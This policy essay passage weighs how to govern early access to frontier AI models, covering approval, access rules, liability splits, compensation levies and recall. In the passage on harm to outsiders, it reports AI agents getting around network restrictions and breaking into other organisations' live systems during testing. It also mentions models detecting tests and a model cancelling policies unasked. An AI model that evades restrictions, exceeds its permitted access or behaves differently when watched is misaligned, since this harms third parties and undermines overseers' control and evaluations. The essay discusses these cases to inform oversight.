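Opponents worry that officials would use approval to punish companies they dislike. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, makes this argument but concedes that a formal process would at least include published reasons and a chance to appeal. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had neither and had to negotiate in private. A third option is a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one.

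Approval settles who decides on a release, but not who pays if an approved model does harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) supports clearer liability laws but warns against giving developers blanket immunity in exchange for certification. Right to Try already gives drug manufacturers something close to blanket immunity without requiring certification.

### Public rules for early access

In May 2026 Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, published a proposal for what it calls "Responsible Advanced Access". It covers models that are very good at finding security flaws, like the one in Project Glasswing. The proposal borrows from a practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the affected company privately and gives it time to make a repair before publishing. That practice has public rules, and the authors want similar rules for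 choosing early customers. The rules would have to answer five questions:

- Who is eligible, and how do they apply?
- What must participants do, such as testing in a structured way and sharing what they learn?
- In what order do organisations get access?
- Who brings the parties together and coordinates them?
- Who sets the terms of use, and what happens to a participant that breaks them?

Outsiders could not have answered most of these questions about the GPT-5.6 preview. The paper's four authors, who all work for Comcast, argue that private selection leaves gaps because no developer knows all the software that banks, power grids and telephone networks depend on. They also argue that it can give a chosen company an advantage over its rivals. That point is fair, although the authors have an interest in broad eligibility because Comcast, a large internet provider, would probably qualify.

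The paper says early access costs both sides money and suggests that governments may have to help with funding and legal protection. It does not say who should pay if a participant harms someone. Legal protection would make companies more willing to take part, but depending on how lawmakers wrote it, it could also stop the people harmed from claiming compensation.

*Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, an online forum post, focuses on monitoring. The main developers and the government would agree on one group of organisations to receive every new model two or three months early. Each organisation would regularly publish a report on whether it considered the model safe yet. Over time, the public could see which organisations had judged well. By contrast, the GPT-5.6 partners sent their feedback privately to an OpenAI account representative.

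These early users would at first have "neither authority nor liability", though a later version might require approval from most of them before a release. Having no liability makes them easy to recruit and encourages frank reports. But an organisation that wrongly called a model safe would lose only some reputation, and people outside the group would bear the harm.

One commenter objected that "trusted" organisations will in practice be already powerful ones, and that months of exclusive access would make them more powerful. The post's author replied that developers could watch how participants used the model and rotate the membership. Rotation would not help much if only a few similar organisations could pass the vetting. The advantage was probably small in a 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's, but three months is much of the time before a better model appears.

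### The developer decides on release, the deployer on each action

*Final Authority in AI Governance* proposes that the developer decide whether to release a dangerous capability and the deployer decide whether a particular action goes ahead. The developer is usually the first to see what a model can do. But if an AI agent is about to send a file to an outside law firm, only the deployer knows whether that firm is an approved recipient. In the insurance case, the insurer knows which policy changes need a human signature.

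The paper cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Its author, Zexun Wang, has designed a system for recording such approvals and acknowledges that this may bias him towards the deployer's side.

One objection is that a deployer can't make good decisions about a model whose faults it can't see. Wang answers that the developer should disclose more, and that hidden faults don't justify letting the developer run other companies' affairs. That is a good answer for a finished model, but during early access the developer may have no results to disclose yet. The deployer can then use its authority well only by keeping the model away from anything the deployer couldn't reverse.

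*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a named person to every important decision. Before acting, the organisation would record who decided, who objected and whether anyone could still stop the action. An outside supervisor would have the power to stop it. In the insurance case, one person would be named for the decision to offer the preview and another for the decision to let the model cancel policies.

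People named as responsible may become too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge each decision on the evidence and warnings available at the time, regardless of the outcome.

### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle in the economics of law that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, so that they have a reason to prevent it. This principle is harder to apply to AI because the developer and the deployer can often each prevent part of the same loss.

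Suppose a previewed model has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $200,000. The developer could run a test that costs $50,000 and halves the chance. The deployer could limit what the model is allowed to do, which costs $20,000 and cuts the chance by a quarter. If the two precautions work independently, the costs are:

| Precautions taken | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total expected cost |
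|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Deployer's limits only | 1.5% | $150,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 |
| Developer's test only | 1% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Both | 0.75% | $75,000 | $70,000 | $145,000 |

It is best to do both. But each company will compare the cost of its own precaution with the loss that it would have to pay itself:

| Who bears the loss | Developer tests? | Deployer sets limits? | Total expected cost |
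|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, under the contract | No | Yes | $170,000 |
| Developer | Yes | No | $150,000 |
| A third party who cannot sue | No | No | $200,000 |
| Whichever company skipped its precaution | Yes | Yes | $145,000 |

Most preview terms resemble the first row, where the developer gains nothing from the test and so, on these numbers, doesn't run it. The deployer could offer to pay for the test, which would reduce its expected losses by $75,000. But it would have to know the test was possible and trust the developer to run it properly.

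Customers may also wait for each other to pay for the test. If 20 customers each faced a possible loss of $1 million, the test would save each of them $10,000, or $200,000 in total. It would cost $50,000, so none of them would buy it alone.

The third-party row is the worst, and it roughly describes the caller whose house flooded. Neither company pays for a precaution, because neither expects to pay for the loss. The caller doesn't know that the preview exists, and so can't bargain with them.

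No fixed percentage split of the loss works in this example, because the developer would run the test only if it bore at least two-thirds of the loss, and the deployer would set limits only if it bore at least 80%. A rule based on fault does better, because a company that skips a sensible precaution risks paying the whole loss. Colorado has moved in this direction with a 2026 law that, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

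A fault rule works only if a court can find out years later which tests were reasonable and who skipped them. It also leaves the victim to bear the 0.75% chance of loss that remains when both companies have been careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes covering this loss for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents by making the developer alone liable, without proof of fault, up to a limit. A cancelled insurance policy would not count as a catastrophe, so the caller would still need some other source of compensation.

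### Could a levy pay the people harmed?

Since 1988 the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid people injured by routine vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose funds the programme, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against, so a measles, mumps and rubella injection is taxed $2.25. If someone suffers a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. By 2025 it had received more than 28,000 claims, compensated about 12,000 of them and paid out over $5 billion. In return, manufacturers have strong protection from lawsuits.

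The United States handles Covid-19 vaccine injury claims under a separate programme for emergency products. This programme is a closer match for early access, since the first recipients got the vaccines before ordinary approval. Claimants have one year to apply, need strong medical evidence and mostly cannot sue the manufacturer. By late 2025 people had filed about 14,000 claims over Covid-19 products, and the programme had paid only a few dozen. A fund like this can leave injured people worse off than ordinary law would, because they lose the right to sue and get very little in return.

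Some countries also require insurance for people injured in research. In Germany, a company running a drug trial must insure its participants for at least €500,000 each against death or lasting disability, whoever was at fault. The United States has no such requirement.

A levy on early access could work like the vaccine tax. Developers would pay into a fund for each preview, and the fund would compensate outsiders who suffered a listed kind of harm, such as a deletion or cancellation that nobody had requested. The caller with the flooded house would not have to prove which company had been careless. Proving the harm might be easier than in medicine, because few vaccine claimants have evidence as clear as a recording of the call and a log showing that the model cancelled a policy without being asked.

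Funding is a bigger problem. The vaccine fund collects small sums on a huge number of doses and compensates about one person per million doses. A preview may have 20 customers. If each faced the example's 0.75% risk of a $10 million loss, a fair levy would raise $1.5 million in total, but there would be about a 14% chance of at least one such loss. All 20 would also use the same model, so one fault could hit several at once. The fund would need a cap on payments, or a government willing to cover the largest losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) mentions proposals for public backstops and shared insurance pools, but notes that such work generally does not show how to estimate the losses.

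Under a flat levy, a careful developer would also pay as much as a careless one. The fund could charge more while tests were unfinished and return some of the money when the developer published its system card. It could also reclaim payments from a company that had skipped an obvious precaution, but that would again give companies a reason to hide what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says this already happens in cyber insurance, where lawyers keep investigators' findings quiet to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The fund should probably reclaim money only in serious cases and protect companies that report a fault promptly.

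### A business can usually wait

Several of these proposals borrow from medicine, but critics doubt the comparison holds. A dying patient may have no other treatment, whereas a business that declines a preview model can usually keep using its existing model.

This is correct, so the rules for most AI previews should be stricter than those for expanded access. The insurance company's telephone line would fail the FDA's requirement that no satisfactory alternative exist. Cyber defenders trying to repair flaws before attackers find them have a better case for early access.

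Most business customers are more like the healthy volunteers in a phase I trial, who take a drug they do not medically need. Researchers start these volunteers on low doses, watch them closely and usually pay them, whereas the GPT-5.6 partners paid OpenAI.

### Harm to people who never agreed

Most of the risk of an unapproved drug falls on the person who agreed to take it, but an AI model can harm someone who has never heard of it. This can happen even before any customer gets early access. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' live systems.

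Requiring developers to finish testing before anyone else uses a model would not protect everyone, because testing can itself cause harm.

US rules allow certain emergency medical studies on patients who cannot consent, for example because they are unconscious after a serious injury. Researchers must first consult the local community and publish their plans, and an independent committee monitors the results. AI developers could take similar steps for a preview that affects the public. However, the rules allow these studies only when the patient might benefit directly from the treatment, and the caller whose policy disappeared had little to gain from the new model.

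### There is no agreed measure of "safe"

AI has no measure equivalent to a cancer trial's count of patients still alive after two years. After the government withdrew and restored Fable 5, Londoño complained that nobody knew what had made it too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. *Certified Safe* compares AI with commercial space launches, for which the FAA limits the expected number of casualties to 0.0001 per launch. Nobody can calculate a figure like that for a language model, because there is no long record of past harm.

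Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is an exception, since a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't, and proposes mandatory government review in that area. Testing whether a model can hack is a good way to decide which models need review. But it measures capability, and a model that is bad at hacking may still delete a customer's files.

Medicine's measures are less reliable than the objection suggests, as Zepzelca's failed trials showed. The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular disease, not whether the drug is safe in general, and a deployer can ask an equally narrow question. If a model makes no unrequested cancellations in 10,000 simulated calls, the supplier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. On a line that takes 1,000 calls a day, a rate near that limit could still produce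 about two unrequested cancellations a week, so the insurer would know that it needed a human check.

This only works if the simulated calls resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both. Unlike a drug, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

### A tested model can change

Unlike a drug, a model can change after its tests. *Certified Safe* considers both ordinary updates and the possibility that a developer might cheat by getting one model certified and then quietly running another. It suggests giving each model an identifying number, as the FDA requires for medical devices.

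Medical devices are a better comparison than drugs because many contain software that changes. Since 2022, device makers have been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and changes that follow the plan do not need a new application. A preview agreement could similarly list which updates a developer may make without notice and which require it to repeat its tests and warn customers.

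### A hosted model is easier to recall than a drug

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the bottles, and more than 100 people died. By contrast, Anthropic received the order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company disabled both models for every customer late that evening.

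The ability to stop a model within hours is the best reason to allow some AI previews on weaker evidence than a drug would need. It can limit the damage from a fault, but only if somebody notices the fault and has the authority to act. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Switching off a model also doesn't restore a deleted file or a cancelled policy.

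The advantage disappears when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In this respect weights are worse than a bad batch of medicine, because people can keep copying them, whereas the medicine eventually runs out. Thieves who stole a hosted model's weights could also keep copying them. A developer that plans to publish weights could still run a hosted preview first, but it should finish its safety tests before anyone can download the weights.
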